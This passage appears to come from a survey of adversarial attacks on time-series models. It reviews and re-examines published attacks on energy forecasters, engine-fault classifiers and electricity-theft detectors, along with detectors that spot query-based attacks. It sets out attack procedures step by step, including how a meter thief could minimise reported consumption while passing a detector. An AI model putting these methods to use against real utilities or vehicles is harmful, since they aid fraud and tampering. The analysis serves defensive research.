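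The forecasters above each learned from the series they were meant to predict. Researchers have since built pretrained forecasters, which learn from large collections of series from many fields and then predict a new one without further training. Developers often publish these models, so an attacker may be able to download the exact one a utility uses, which makes full access to the model a realistic assumption.

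In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six such models on eight datasets. They limited the size of each change and let the attacker alter from a quarter to all of the 128 input points. When the attacker could not alter every point, the attack changed the most recent ones, because the forecasts were most sensitive to those.

With full access, they ran PGD for 300 steps. This worked on only four models, because Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into discrete bins, which blocks the gradient. For an attacker limited to queries, they used a method called SimBA:

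1. Pick a random pattern from a fixed set, such as a change at one point or a short wave.
2. Add a small amount of it to the series and ask the model for a new forecast.
3. Keep the change if the forecast has moved further from the original. If not, try subtracting the pattern.
4. Go on with a pattern not yet used.

Their measure is the relative error deviation, which is the change in error caused by the attack divided by the error before it. A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means the error doubled. The table gives it as a percentage for the three energy datasets, which cover the electricity consumption of 370 customers, readings from an electricity transformer, and solar power output. Each figure is an average over 16 combinations of the two limits.

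| Rise in forecast error | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai | Chronos | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, PGD | 2,725% | 19% | 18% | 31% | – | – |
| Consumption, queries | 145% | 37% | 0% | 6% | 5% | 53% |
| Transformer, PGD | 3,245% | 20% | 58% | 163% | – | – |
| Transformer, queries | 166% | 80% | 6% | 63% | 50% | 136% |
| Solar, PGD | 4,879% | 65% | 34% | 105% | – | – |
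| Solar, queries | 303% | 143% | 6% | 72% | 63% | 164% |

Before the attack, five of the six models had errors of 27% or 28% of average consumption on the consumption data, and TabPFN-TS had an error of 34%. Under PGD, TimesFM's error grew to roughly 23 times that of UniTS. A utility that compared the models only by their accuracy before the attack would not learn which one an attacker could mislead.

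The attack raises TimesFM's error from 27% of consumption to 28 times that, or more than seven times the average consumption. An operator would reject such a forecast at a glance. Smaller increases in error, such as the 31% on Moirai, may be more useful to an attacker.

TimeMoE's apparent resistance to PGD is doubtful. On all three energy datasets, the query-based attack raised its error more than PGD did. PGD has full access to the model, and an attacker with full access can do everything that one limited to queries can, so PGD must have missed much of the possible damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's switching between specialised sub-networks disturbs the gradient. UniTS resisted both attacks fairly well, which they attribute to its training on several kinds of task at once.

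The perturbations were larger than those typical of the classification studies. The limits ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input series. For a series with a standard deviation of 1, that allows changes of 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, compared with the usual 0.1. Taken literally, the rule also depends on the unit of measurement, because variance is in squared units. For consumption with a standard deviation of 300 watts, the lowest limit would be 22,500 watts if the data were in watts, but 22.5 watts if they were in kilowatts. The results make sense only if the data were rescaled first.

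Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer forecasts towards a chosen target, and measured how much of the distance between the normal forecast and the target the attack closed. Averaged over all eight datasets, PGD closed 58% of the distance when the target was TimesFM's own forecast turned upside down, and almost 80% when it was a steady drift. When the target changed only one quarter of the forecast, PGD closed less than 30% of the distance on TimesFM and almost none on Moirai, and it left TimeMoE and UniTS several times further from the target than they had started. Hiding only the evening peak, which might be the most useful attack on a grid, would require this kind of local change.

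### Readings that arrive one at a time

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has the whole input and can change all of it. But a meter delivers its readings one at a time, and two papers from 2026 address different parts of the problem this creates for an attacker.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a forecaster as data arrive, at fewer than 10% of time steps. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts the next reading. The attacker has full access to it but keeps only a limited stretch of recent data. A companion model gives a range around each forecast within which the true value should usually fall, and the attacker perturbs the input only when the width of this range is among the largest tenth of recent widths. A wide range means that the forecaster is unsure, and many of the attacks fell in periods of peak demand, when consumption is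 hard to predict. The paper nevertheless describes the attacked moments as ones when the forecaster is confident.

They tested the method on the household that Mode and Hoque had used and on 25 homes around Austin, Texas, with each measurement scaled from 0 to 1. Under BIM with ε = 0.05, the RMSE on the household data was 0.280, against 0.129 for an earlier attack that did not select when to perturb the data. For the Austin homes, the figures were 0.241 and 0.100. The paper's claim that the method raises error to as much as 2.17 and 2.42 times that of the earlier attack comes from these results, which show the largest gaps.

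Those factors compare attacked forecasts with each other rather than with clean ones. The RMSE covers only the attacked moments, and the paper gives no clean error for the same moments. Forecasts have larger errors in volatile periods anyway, so some of the gap would remain without an attack. At ε = 0.15, the advantage under BIM on the household data had shrunk to 0.310 against 0.287. The method did make the attacks harder to detect. On the household data at ε = 0.05, a detector's F1 score for BIM inputs fell from 0.434 to 0.248.

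*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* starts from the fact that a forecaster's successive inputs overlap. A forecaster that reads the last 96 hours uses Monday's 6 p.m. reading in 96 successive forecasts. An ordinary attack computes a separate perturbation for each forecast, so it may raise that reading for one and lower it for the next. A tampered meter can store only one value for that hour, so most published attacks on forecasters could not be carried out as published.

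The paper's remedy is to compute a single change for each hour. It sums the gradients from every window that contains the hour and moves the reading in the direction of the total, with some momentum from earlier steps. No reading may change by more than 10% of its own value. Applied to raw meter data, this limit would keep a zero reading at zero, whereas a limit in standard deviations would let it change.

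The tests used four recent forecasters, each predicting the next 96 hours. The researchers made FGSM and BIM obey the same rule by randomly picking one of the conflicting changes for each hour. The table gives the average rise in mean squared error. The transfer columns cover perturbations computed on one forecaster and applied to the other three.

| Attack | Transformer data, full access | Transformer data, transfer | Consumption data, full access | Consumption data, transfer |
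|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| BIM | 6.3% | 4.2% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| One change per hour | 10.9% | 6.5% | 25.7% | 8.0% |

The 25.7% rise in mean squared error is due largely to one forecaster, iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, while the errors of the other three rose by 15% to 24%. The overall rise is equivalent to only about 12% in RMSE, the measure used in the household study.

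Attacks do much less damage when each hour must have the same value in every window that includes it. On road-traffic data, FGSM raised the mean squared error of the TimesNet forecaster by 86% when each window could have its own perturbation. Under the constraint, FGSM raised it by only 4% and the new method by 15%. Much of the damage in earlier studies of sliding forecasts may therefore come from changes that nobody could make to a real record.

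The methods in the two 2026 papers are not yet compatible. *INTARG* does not require a reading to keep the same false value when the next forecast reuses it. The consistent method, however, needs future data. To alter Monday's 6 p.m. reading, it needs the inputs and target values for the following 191 hours, almost eight days, because the last window containing that reading begins with it. An attacker could therefore use this method to alter a stored record, but not the readings of a meter that is still running.

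## Tests in which the attacker cannot see the model

Utilities and carmakers rarely publish the networks they use, so a real attacker will often lack access to the gradients. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested transfer, which does not need that access, by giving FCN the series they had perturbed to mislead ResNet.

### From ResNet to FCN

Over the 85 datasets, FGSM perturbations reduced FCN's accuracy by an average of 38.2 percentage points, and BIM perturbations reduced it by 42.8. By the paper's figures, ResNet had lost 43.2 and 56.89 points, so almost nine tenths of FGSM's effect and about three quarters of BIM's carried over to FCN. Much less carried over on the engine data. The table gives accuracy in percent and losses in percentage points.

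| Dataset | FCN before attack | FGSM from ResNet | BIM from ResNet | FCN's loss under BIM | ResNet's loss under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 90.1 | 59.6 | 57.3 | 32.8 | 70.2 |
| FordB | 88.2 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 20.5 | 76.8 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 96.1 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

FCN loses less than half as much accuracy as ResNet on FordA, and just over a quarter as much on FordB. Its accuracy also stays above the 50% expected from guessing. This matters to an attacker hiding an engine fault, because ResNet must have missed most of the faulty engines, whereas FCN could in principle have caught them all, since its errors could all be false alarms.

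A linear example helps to explain why a perturbation computed on one model keeps only part of its effect on another. Suppose the weights of linear classifiers A and B all have the same size but sometimes differ in sign. FGSM computed on A moves every measurement in the direction that lowers A's score for the correct class. The same change lowers B's score where the signs agree and raises it where they differ. If the signs agree at three quarters of the time points, B's score falls by 3/4 − 1/4, or half, of the largest possible amount. If they agree at half of the points, the shifts cancel, as they would on average for random noise. Some agreement is likely because, as *GENADA* notes, models trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions.

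BIM's advantage over FGSM is much smaller on a network other than the one used to compute the perturbations. On FordA, perturbations computed on ResNet lowered ResNet's accuracy by 12.3 points more with BIM than with FGSM, but lowered FCN's by only 2.3 points more. On FordB, the differences were 13.5 and 2.3 points. BIM's small steps probably follow curves in ResNet's loss that are absent from FCN's.

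On ItalyPowerDemand, the perturbations computed on ResNet reduced FCN's accuracy more than ResNet's: FCN correctly classified about 67 fewer of the 1,029 test days, compared with 44 fewer for ResNet. An attack computed on FCN would probably have reduced its accuracy further. Part of the resistance in the original result is therefore specific to that ResNet.

The transfer losses may also be slightly too low, because the attack used ResNet's predicted labels. For the 8.2% of FordA's test series that ResNet already misclassified, the perturbation may have helped FCN classify them correctly. Using true labels could have lowered FCN's accuracy on FordA by up to 8.2 points more.

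FCN and ResNet have similar designs. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) tried the same published BIM perturbations on an LSTM, which has a very different design. They report an average success rate of 19.5% over ten datasets from the archive, and 6.8% on ItalyPowerDemand.

Even these low rates overstate the transfer. On several two-class datasets, the strongest attacks have a success rate exactly equal to the network's original accuracy, for example 96.5% on ItalyPowerDemand. This would happen if the attack flipped every answer and the rate counted every wrong answer, including those that were wrong before the attack. The LSTM already misclassified 3.5% of the days, so the perturbations transferred from a convolutional network added only about 3.3 points of error. On three other datasets where the same comparison is possible, they added one or two points.

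Perturbations can transfer from convolutional to recurrent networks. In Mode and Hoque's tests on household electricity forecasts, perturbations computed on a convolutional network kept about four fifths of their effect on two recurrent ones. These tests used larger changes and a different task, either of which could explain the transfer, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

Attacks on models that forecast total electricity consumption also weaken sharply. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, the strongest attack did less than a third as much damage when transferred from another model as it did with full access to the target model.

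### A substitute trained on the target's answers

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, set stricter conditions than the test with FCN. Their attacker does not have the target's training series or its class probabilities, and sees only the label that the target gives to each series. They tested the attack on 42 datasets from the archive, with FCN as one of the targets:

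1. Divide the dataset's test series into two halves with the same mix of classes.
2. Submit each series in one half to the target once and record the label.
3. Train a small convolutional network, the substitute, to reproduce those labels.
4. Train a generator, a second network that takes a series and the substitute's gradient and produces an altered series. Its training rewards it for pushing the substitute toward a chosen class and penalises it for changing the series much.
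5. Give the altered series to the target. Count a success only if the target classified the original correctly and the altered series wrongly.

In the white-box version, the generator learns directly from FCN's gradients. The table gives the number of successes and the typical change per reading, which is the square root of the mean squared error that Karim and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Black-box successes | Typical change | White-box successes | Typical change |
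|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 103 | 0.34 | 796 | 0.30 |
| FordB | 761 | 0.34 | 868 | 0.34 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 41 | 0.28 | 182 | 0.46 |

Hiding the model from the attacker removed almost nine tenths of the successful attacks on FordA but only an eighth on FordB. The transfer from ResNet to FCN showed the opposite pattern, with more of the damage carried over on FordA than on FordB. The two datasets pose the same task on the same kind of recording, so the reversal probably comes from details of the attacks and the training runs. A single transfer figure for engine noise would therefore be unreliable.

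Karim and colleagues don't state denominators for the counts, so they are hard to turn into rates. The 868 successes on FordB exceed the 810 test series in the archive's current split, and the attacker was supposed to use only half of the test series. The FordB counts would fit if Karim and colleagues had tested on the larger part of the dataset, which has 3,636 series. Half of that is 1,818, which would make the two counts 42% and 48%. On ItalyPowerDemand, half of the 1,029 test days is about 514, so the counts would be about 8% and 35%.

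Both pairs of percentages also have a ceiling well below 100%. The attack always targeted the same class, so it was not meant to change the answer for series that FCN already placed there. On a two-class dataset, those are about half of the series.

The changes had no fixed size limit and were at least about three times the usual 0.1. On ItalyPowerDemand, the white-box changes were much larger than the black-box ones, which may explain part of the gap between 182 and 41. The number of successes also depends on the target class. On Trace, an artificial dataset, the white-box attack on FCN succeeded once when aimed at one class and 37 times when aimed at another.

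Karim and colleagues also attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that stretches and compresses series in time before comparing them. This classifier has no gradient, so even an attacker with full access needs a substitute model. Access to the classifier's probabilities made little difference. The black-box attack succeeded 249 times on FordA and 238 times on FordB, while the white-box attack succeeded 247 and 223 times.

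The trained generator also altered series from the other half of the test set, which had not been used to train it or the substitute, and some of these caused errors in the target model. An attacker could therefore collect the target's outputs once and then alter new recordings without querying it again. But these recordings came from the same dataset as the target's training series. A rival carmaker whose recordings came from different engines and microphones would have a harder task.

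### Estimating a gradient from the model's answers

An attacker who can submit series to the real model doesn't need a substitute. If the model returns class probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one reading at a time, as in the attack on the Swiss load forecasts. On a 500-point engine recording, each estimate takes at least 501 queries, including one for the unaltered series, so ten BIM steps take at least 5,010. On a 24-hour demand curve, one estimate takes 25 queries and ten steps take 250. ItalyPowerDemand therefore takes fewer queries to attack, although gradient attacks did much less damage to it.

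Methods such as SPSA and AutoZOOM use fewer queries by changing all the readings at once in a random direction and averaging the result over several directions. This can go wrong when the model multiplies its inputs together. Suppose the score is the product of two readings, 3 and 2. The true gradient is 2 for the first reading and 3 for the second. If the attacker raises the first reading and lowers the second by the same small amount, the score falls at a rate of 1. The estimated gradient is then −1 for the first reading, which has the wrong sign, and +1 for the second. Raising both readings together gives an estimate of 5 for each. Averaging the two estimates gives the true gradient, but a long series has too many directions for an attacker to try them all.

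Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, argue that this problem is worse for recurrent and attention-based networks, which multiply inputs together, than for convolutional ones, which behave almost linearly. Their own attack, BlackTreeS, nudges readings separately but first narrows down which ones to nudge:

1. Split the series into a few regions, nudge each whole region and measure how far the model's output moves.
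2. Keep the regions with the largest effect, split each of them again and repeat until the regions are single readings.
3. Estimate the gradient at the 20 selected readings and change only those.
4. If the model still does not give the wanted label, search again and alter more readings, up to a total of 100.

They tested it on three datasets with ε = 0.3, three times the usual budget. The attacks were targeted, so only one particular wrong label counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent on UWave, a hand-gesture dataset with eight classes and 88 test series. The average covers five networks, including a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM.

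| Attack | What the attacker uses | Average | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradients | 25.9 | 43.2 | 11.4 |
| PGD | gradients | 41.6 | 58.0 | 21.6 |
| Substitute model | a trained copy | 10.9 | 33.0 | 6.8 |
| SPSA | probabilities | 45.0 | 98.9 | 19.3 |
| AutoZOOM | probabilities | 52.3 | 100 | 19.3 |
| BlackTreeS | probabilities | 57.5 | 100 | 27.3 |

Query attacks almost always succeeded against the CNN and usually failed against the LSTM. Attacks built on a substitute model did badly against both. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the variety of classifier designs that a substitute would have to imitate, and the difference between the CNN and LSTM results supports their explanation.

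The white-box results in the table can't be the best possible. PGD, which uses the exact gradient, succeeded on 58% of attempts against the CNN, while AutoZOOM, which estimates it, succeeded on all of them. An attacker with full access could also run AutoZOOM, so PGD must have been badly set up for this task. BlackTreeS's lead over PGD is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker loses by not seeing the model.

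BlackTreeS did better on the other two datasets, with average success rates of 70.3% on Climate and 93.8% on Eye. Climate has three classes and Eye has two, so a particular wrong label is easier to reach than on UWave. When Ding and colleagues replaced the search for important readings with a random choice of the same number, success on UWave fell from 57.5% to 27.5%.

The number of queries matters because services often limit or charge for them. In Ding and colleagues' formula, it grows with the product of the readings kept, the parts in each split and the levels in the tree. With 20 readings, four parts and UWave's 315 time steps, this gives about 330 queries per search. UWave has three channels, so nudging every reading in turn would take about 945. An attack may need several searches, which suggests a total of several hundred to perhaps two thousand queries per gesture. On a 24-point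 demand curve, the tree would save no queries compared with nudging every reading.

Changing few readings also made the attack harder to notice. Ding and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary series, and flagged series that it rebuilt badly. On UWave, this caught 14.3% of the series altered by BlackTreeS, 59.8% of those altered by PGD, and all of those altered by SPSA.

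### Attacks that see only the label

Many systems do not reveal probabilities. A household trying to fool an energy-theft detector might learn only whether the detector raised an alarm, and a small change to one reading would rarely alter the result.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by trial and error. Their method, DBAR, keeps a probability distribution over possible perturbations and repeatedly draws samples from it. Each sample $\eta$ earns a reward of

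$$r = \frac{\pm 1}{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty},$$

with a plus sign if the label changes and a minus sign if it does not. The denominator is the largest change at any single point. A successful perturbation of size 0.2 earns 5 and one of size 0.1 earns 10, so the method learns to shrink perturbations that work. A failure at 0.2 costs 5 and a failure at 0.1 costs 10, so it learns to enlarge perturbations that don't. After each batch of samples, it shifts the distribution toward the ones with the highest rewards.

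One study compared DBAR with FGSM and BIM on a time-series ResNet and ten datasets, and counted an attack as successful only if its perturbation was smaller than 0.1. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | DBAR (labels only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| ElectricDevices | 34 | 58 | 100 |
| Car | 76 | 92 | 80 |
| Outlines of finger bones, by age | 78 | 79 | 64 |

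DBAR did better than BIM on six datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. Its result on ItalyPowerDemand shows that at least a fifth of the days have a perturbation smaller than 0.1 that changes the network's answer. FGSM and BIM missed most of them. If DBAR's success rate covers only days that the network had classified correctly, as it does in Huang and colleagues' image tests, accuracy would fall from 96% to about 77%, a loss of about 19 points, compared with 4.3 points under BIM in the original study.

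A vanishing gradient may be the cause, as it would stop FGSM and BIM but not DBAR. Huang and colleagues explain the difference only by saying that the methods find perturbations in different ways. The dataset still looks harder to attack than most, because 20% is among DBAR's lowest rates.

On ElectricDevices, some of the gap comes from a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues' BIM succeeded on 58% of the series, while Rathore and colleagues' BIM succeeded on about 70% with the same budget. A label-only attack that succeeds on every series still does far better than either.

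DBAR probably needs very many queries. In their image tests, Huang and colleagues capped every attack at 20,000 queries per image. For time series, they removed a limit on the number of steps and started from random changes with a standard deviation of 80, which would completely hide a z-normalised series. The method then has to shrink these changes by a factor of several hundred. They do not report how many queries the time-series attacks took.

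Two older label-only attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, start from an input the model already labels differently and move it step by step toward the original, checking that the label stays wrong. To attack a winter day, for example, an attacker could start from a summer day. Wang and colleagues ran both attacks on their LSTM for ItalyPowerDemand. HopSkipJump made 96.5% of the answers wrong, which means it flipped every answer, and Boundary Attack made 93.0% wrong.

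Neither attack had to keep within 0.1, so these rates aren't comparable with DBAR's 20%. Wang and colleagues report that, relative to the range of the data, HopSkipJump's perturbations were on average about 1.6 times as large as the transferred perturbations, which had a budget of 0.1, and Boundary Attack's were about 1.4 times as large. Changing this network's output therefore seems to take perturbations only a little larger than the usual budget on most days. HopSkipJump took about two seconds to find each altered day, and Boundary Attack took less than one.

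A winter day altered to look more like a summer day may no longer be clearly a winter day. Wang and colleagues check for this with a ratio they call the camouflage coefficient. It divides the altered day's distance from the average day of its own class by its distance from the average day of the wrong class, after adjusting each distance for how widely the class is spread. A value above 1 means the altered day resembles the wrong class more than its own.

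On ItalyPowerDemand, the coefficient averaged 0.88 for the two label-only attacks and 1.16 for FGSM and PGD. Their perturbations were about three times as large as the transferred ones, which suggests a budget of 0.3, the same budget at which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that FGSM could flip one day's label. By this measure, when a network changes its answer at ε = 0.3, the new answer may often be correct.

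### What the tests let the attacker know

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the model, how much the model's answers reveal, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. The time-series tests differ widely in these respects.

| Test | Attacker's data | Model's answers | Limit on the change |
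|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, ResNet to FCN | the target's own training series | none | 0.1 |
| Karim and colleagues | other series from the same dataset | labels | none fixed |
| Ding and colleagues, BlackTreeS | only the series under attack | probabilities | 0.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, DBAR | only the series under attack | labels | 0.1 |

None of these tests covers an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, such as Spanish demand curves for an attack on an Italian model, or recordings of a different engine. Suya and colleagues found the same gap in research on image attacks and consider this kind of attacker the most realistic case. They also cite evidence that image attacks succeed much less often when the attacker's data no longer overlap with the target's.

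Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that knowing the target's training dataset and number of classes inflates the transfer rates of image attacks. In engine diagnosis, an attacker would already know the number of classes, because the classifier only decides whether a symptom is present, but having the training recordings is a real advantage. FCN's 32.8-point accuracy loss on FordA would probably be smaller if the attacker had to record their own engines.

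Someone attacking an image classifier can often download a strong network trained on similar images. Suya and colleagues warn that such networks may not exist in other fields, especially where security matters. Pretrained forecasting models are now widely available for time series, but someone attacking an engine-fault classifier would still have to train a substitute.

Weak comparisons can also make a new attack look better than it is. In one image test, a published attack that used four substitute models to guide its queries needed 1,242 queries on average, while an older attack that used no substitutes needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues reran the test and gave the older attack the same substitutes, simply by first trying perturbations computed on them and then using queries only on the images where those perturbations failed. Its average fell to 117 queries, and every attack succeeded.

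None of the time-series tests in the table combines transfer with queries like this. On FordA, the transferred BIM perturbations leave 43% of FCN's answers wrong, so an attacker would need queries only for the rest. The separate results for transfer and for queries may therefore understate what an attacker could do with both.

Short attacks can also make transfer look weaker than it is. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on image classifiers for longer than usual. A perturbation typically fooled the substitute almost immediately, but its success on the target model kept rising long afterwards. For one attack, success rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and most of this gain came after the substitute was fooled.

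Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used ten BIM steps. A longer attack might have reduced FCN's accuracy further, but attacks on an image network trained on perturbed images were most successful after about ten steps. They also did not use the techniques that image researchers use to improve transfer, such as averaging gradients over several slightly altered copies of the input or attacking several substitutes at once.

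Suya and colleagues also recommend testing in hard settings, because many attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time in easy ones and so look equally good. Ding and colleagues' targeted test is harder in one respect than the transfer from ResNet to FCN, because the attacker must make the model give a particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer.

In hard settings, attackers succeed much less often when they see only the model's predicted labels. In the targeted image tests that Suya and colleagues describe, where the attacker must cause a specific wrong label, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images after 10,000 queries, while attacks that used all the model's probabilities succeeded on nearly all images. DBAR's good results on time series come from the easier task of causing any error.

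### Spotting an attacker by the queries

A model's owner can look for the long runs of nearly identical inputs that query attacks produce. Label-only attacks on images often need up to tens of thousands of such inputs. But innocent inputs can be nearly identical too. Blacklight, an older detector that looks only for similarity, raised many false alarms on still frames from a surveillance camera.

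*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* adds a check on the model's own answers. The detector works in two stages:

1. Round each input's values with some randomness, cut the result into small windows and compare a random selection of these with windows from earlier inputs. Group the inputs that share many windows.
2. For each group of at least 15 inputs, follow the probability of the class that the model gave to the first one. If a statistical test finds that successive values depend on one another, report an attack.

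The second stage relies on an attacker choosing each query based on earlier answers, which tends to make the probability drift in one direction. For unrelated photographs or camera frames, the probability should rise and fall without a pattern.

On ImageNet photographs, averaged over five attacks, the new detector caught all of the attackers' queries with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Blacklight caught 91% with a false-alarm rate of 42%. Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms, but it then caught only 54%. An attacker can try to avoid detection by adding random noise to every query so that the queries look less alike. Evading the new detector this way required so much noise that the attack no longer worked.

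On images, the detector needed between 20 and 45 queries on average to detect an attack. If it were as quick on time series, it would stop an attack on an engine-noise classifier long before the attacker had estimated a single gradient. On a 24-hour demand curve, a gradient estimate takes only 25 queries, so an attacker might finish one or two steps before being detected.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for electricity data than for photographs. One country's demand curves on successive weekdays look much alike, so they could pass the first stage together. The second stage might not clear them, because the probability of "winter" rises and falls slowly with the seasons. A year of legitimate daily queries could then look like an attacker's search for the decision boundary. The problem is even greater for a forecaster, because its successive inputs overlap almost completely.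 The test would have to be adapted for series that naturally change slowly.

Model owners can also round the probabilities they return or add noise to them, which hampers attacks that estimate gradients from those probabilities. They can return only a label instead, though DBAR worked with labels alone.

Transfer attacks leave much less evidence. In the ResNet-to-FCN test, the attacker sends the target no queries before the final perturbed series. Karim and colleagues' attacker sends each recording only once, and the recordings are ordinary and need not resemble one another, so a detector that looks for similar queries would find little.

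## Theft detection, in-vehicle networks and other security uses

Most of the attacks described so far had to keep the altered series close to the original. That restriction makes sense when someone might compare the two, but it often doesn't apply when a model is used for security. A household that steals electricity controls its own meter, and the utility never receives the true readings, so the household has no reason to keep its false readings within a tenth of a standard deviation of the true ones. An intruder on a car's internal network can write false messages from scratch, and has no reason to stay within that limit either.

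These attackers benefit only when the detector misses an attack, because a thief gains nothing from an alarm over an honest day. The false data must also achieve something, such as a low bill or a wrong gear reading, and pass any other checks that the utility or carmaker runs alongside the model. Accuracy at a fixed ε does little to show whether an attack meets these conditions.

### Stealing electricity

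*SearchFromFree* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020) quotes an estimate that electricity theft costs US utilities up to $6 billion a year. Smart meters let a thief tamper with the reported readings instead of bypassing the meter, and researchers have proposed neural networks that classify a household's daily readings as honest or false. *SearchFromFree* and a longer version of the same study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020), test how well three such networks withstand attack. AMI stands for advanced metering infrastructure, the system that connects smart meters to the utility.

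If a thief reports the readings $a_1, \dots, a_{48}$ for the 48 half-hours of a day, the aim is

$$\min \sum_{t=1}^{48} a_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(a) = \text{honest}, \quad a_t \geq 0 .$$

The original series no longer appears in the problem. If the price of electricity is the same all day, the sum of the readings is proportional to the bill, so the thief minimises the bill rather than the size of the change. The only physical limit is that no reading may be negative.

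The readings come from a trial of smart meters with more than 5,000 Irish customers in 2009 and 2010. Li and colleagues assumed that all the recorded days were honest, because the customers had volunteered. Real records of theft are scarce, so they drew 180,000 days at random and falsified half of them in one of six ways:

- multiplying the whole day by one fraction between 0.1 and 0.8;
- multiplying each reading by its own random fraction;
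- reporting zero for part of the day;
- reporting the day's average at every reading;
- reporting the average multiplied by a random fraction at each reading;
- reporting the day's readings in reverse order.

The fourth and sixth methods leave the day's total unchanged, so they pay off only where the price varies by time of day.

Li and colleagues built the attacker's set of days in the same way as the utility's. They trained a feed-forward, a convolutional and a recurrent network on each set, with slightly different layer sizes for the attacker. Both sets come from a pool of more than 2.5 million days, so no more than about 7% of the attacker's days should also be in the utility's set. But the two sets share the same customers, years and simulated thefts, so they match more closely than a real thief's data would match the utility's. The attacker also knew which type of network to imitate.

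The attack starts from near-zero readings, which all three networks recognised as false, and uses the gradient to find small increases that change the network's classification. The table shows the share of 1,000 false days that each network detected, according to Li and colleagues, and the average consumption the thief reported. An honest day averaged 32.05 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Honest days flagged | Detected, full access | Reported | Detected, no access | Reported |
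|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 86.9% | 10.0% | 0% | 0.76 kWh | 0% | 0.75 kWh |
| Convolutional | 93.5% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 0.18 kWh | 31% | 1.59 kWh |
| Recurrent | 97.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.17 kWh | 21% | 0.28 kWh |

With full access, the thief could report less than 3% of normal consumption and almost never set off an alarm. Without access, the thief still went undetected on more than two thirds of days while paying at most 5% of the normal bill.

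However, a thief steals every day, so a detection rate of 21% per day gives the utility repeated chances to detect the theft. Over 30 days, the recurrent network would raise about six alarms against the thief and fewer than one against an average honest household, so a utility that counted alarms over a month could probably tell them apart. The convolutional network would raise about nine alarms against the thief and two against the honest household. The feed-forward network would raise none against the thief and three against the honest household, so counting its alarms would lead the utility to suspect the wrong customer. These figures assume that false alarms fall evenly on honest households, but people with unusual habits probably attract more of them.

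### Simple thieves and transferred attacks

Li and colleagues compared their attack with two methods of theft that use no gradients. In the first, the thief multiplies the true readings by a constant fraction. To evade detection in at least 65% of cases, this thief had to report more than 20 kWh a day, or about 65% of real consumption. In the second, the thief reports random readings up to some maximum. The convolutional and recurrent networks detected more than 95% of such days, because real households don't use electricity at random.

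The first thief's success shows a weakness that is not apparent from the networks' accuracy. Thefts with fractions between 0.65 and 0.8 make up about a fifth of the first kind of simulated theft, and less than 4% of all simulated thefts if the six kinds are equally common. A network can miss most of these mild thefts and still classify more than 97% of the test days correctly.

Some attacks worked far less well when the attacker lacked full access to the detection network. DeepFool, which changes the input step by step until the answer flips, reduced detection to 0% on all three networks when the attacker had full access. When the attacker computed the false days on a substitute network instead, the convolutional and recurrent networks detected all of them. DeepFool stops just past the substitute's decision boundary, which differs slightly from the utility's.

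FGSM transferred better because its single large step went well past the decision boundary. Without access to the target model, it evaded the feed-forward network every time at 1.4 kWh a day and the recurrent network more than 90% of the time at 2.9 kWh a day. It evaded the convolutional network in at most 32% of cases, compared with 44% with full access.

In the longer study, a version of the iterative attack that continued after the substitute model's classification flipped evaded the convolutional network more than 70% of the time while reporting less than 4 kWh. Longer attacks also transferred better in Suya and colleagues' image experiments. However, going further past the decision boundary also raises a thief's bill.

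### Checks that surround the model

The networks' weakness at very low consumption probably comes from their training data. Most of the simulated thefts kept a substantial part of the day's consumption, so few training days had totals near 0.2 kWh. The networks learned to classify days of almost exactly zero consumption as false, but their outputs just above zero were close to arbitrary.

A simple rule that flags every day below 2 kWh could cover this gap. A refrigerator alone uses around 1 kWh a day, so a total of 0.28 kWh is implausible for an occupied home. The rule would catch the average false day in every row of the table, but it would also flag empty houses. The thief could evade it by reporting 4 kWh a day and still be billed for only an eighth of normal use.

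The utility could also compare each day with the household's own history. The networks in the study classify each day separately, so they cannot detect that consumption fell from 32 kWh to 1 kWh from one day to the next and stayed there. A thief could avoid a sudden drop by reducing the readings gradually, but would pay higher bills for some months.

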